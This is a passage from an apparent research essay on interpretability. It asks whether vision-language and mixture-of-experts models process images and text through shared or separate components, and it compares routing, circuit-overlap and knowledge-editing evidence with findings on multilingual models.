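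The method also favours neurons near the output, because it counts only a neuron's direct effect on the answer. A shared store in the middle layers could pass the same fact to two sets of late neurons without appearing on either list. The separation also varies by model. In InstructBLIP, the important neurons were in earlier layers when there was a picture, but in LLaVA and Qwen-VL they were mostly in the late layers for all three kinds of question.

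### Models that learn from pictures from the start

In all these cases, the separation might result from joining an encoder to an already trained language model. Mixture-of-experts models trained on text and images together can help check this.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports such a check in models trained on text and images from scratch. Many experts came to specialise in one or the other, although nobody had assigned them to a modality, and several handled both. The specialisation was strongest in the early layers, declined through the middle and rose again at the end. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning a model on images. In the first and last layers, the experts that processed the most image tokens were among those that processed the fewest text tokens, and this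 division was weaker in the middle layers.

Bandarkar and colleagues found this pattern for languages, and hub and spokes should produce it, but it isn't universal. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) examined a model with 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts, trained on a trillion tokens of mixed data. Text experts dominated the early layers, and the number of image experts and of experts for both modalities grew with depth. The images in this model came through a pretrained encoder, which may have done the processing that early image experts do in other models. The model also used largely the same experts to describe images as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

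Routing is a coarse measure, but it does show that separate parts for images can develop without an adapter.

### Is this stronger evidence than the evidence from languages?

The evidence is stronger against the claim that the same components process meaning for every input. The circuits for a picture and for the equivalent text had a corrected overlap of 18 per cent, whereas 20 of the 27 multilingual features that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku were active in English, French and Chinese. The contrast is large, though the two figures measure different things. Changes to knowledge also seem to spread less easily between images and text than between languages. Facts that Lizzo and Heck erased in English also disappeared in Spanish and Italian, while facts that Fu and colleagues changed with a picture often stayed unchanged in text.

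The comparison between languages and images isn't entirely fair, because models usually learn them differently. A multilingual model usually trains on its languages together throughout and reads them all through one tokenizer. Most of the vision models here learned language first and received images through a separately trained network. Gemma 3 is a partial exception because its decoder trained on images from the beginning, but it still receives them through an encoder. Low overlap in such models may reflect the order of training more than any need to represent visual and verbal meaning separately.

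Most of the separation is also where the spokes would be. Nikankin and colleagues found interchangeable components where the model interprets the question and produces the answer, but none where it processes the picture. In two of the three audio models, recognising a sound depended on neurons that also responded to its written description. Only the editing experiments point to separate stores of facts, and they lack the control with an unrelated picture. Exchanging components in an early-fusion model such as Chameleon would be a better test, because any separate store it revealed would have developed during joint training.
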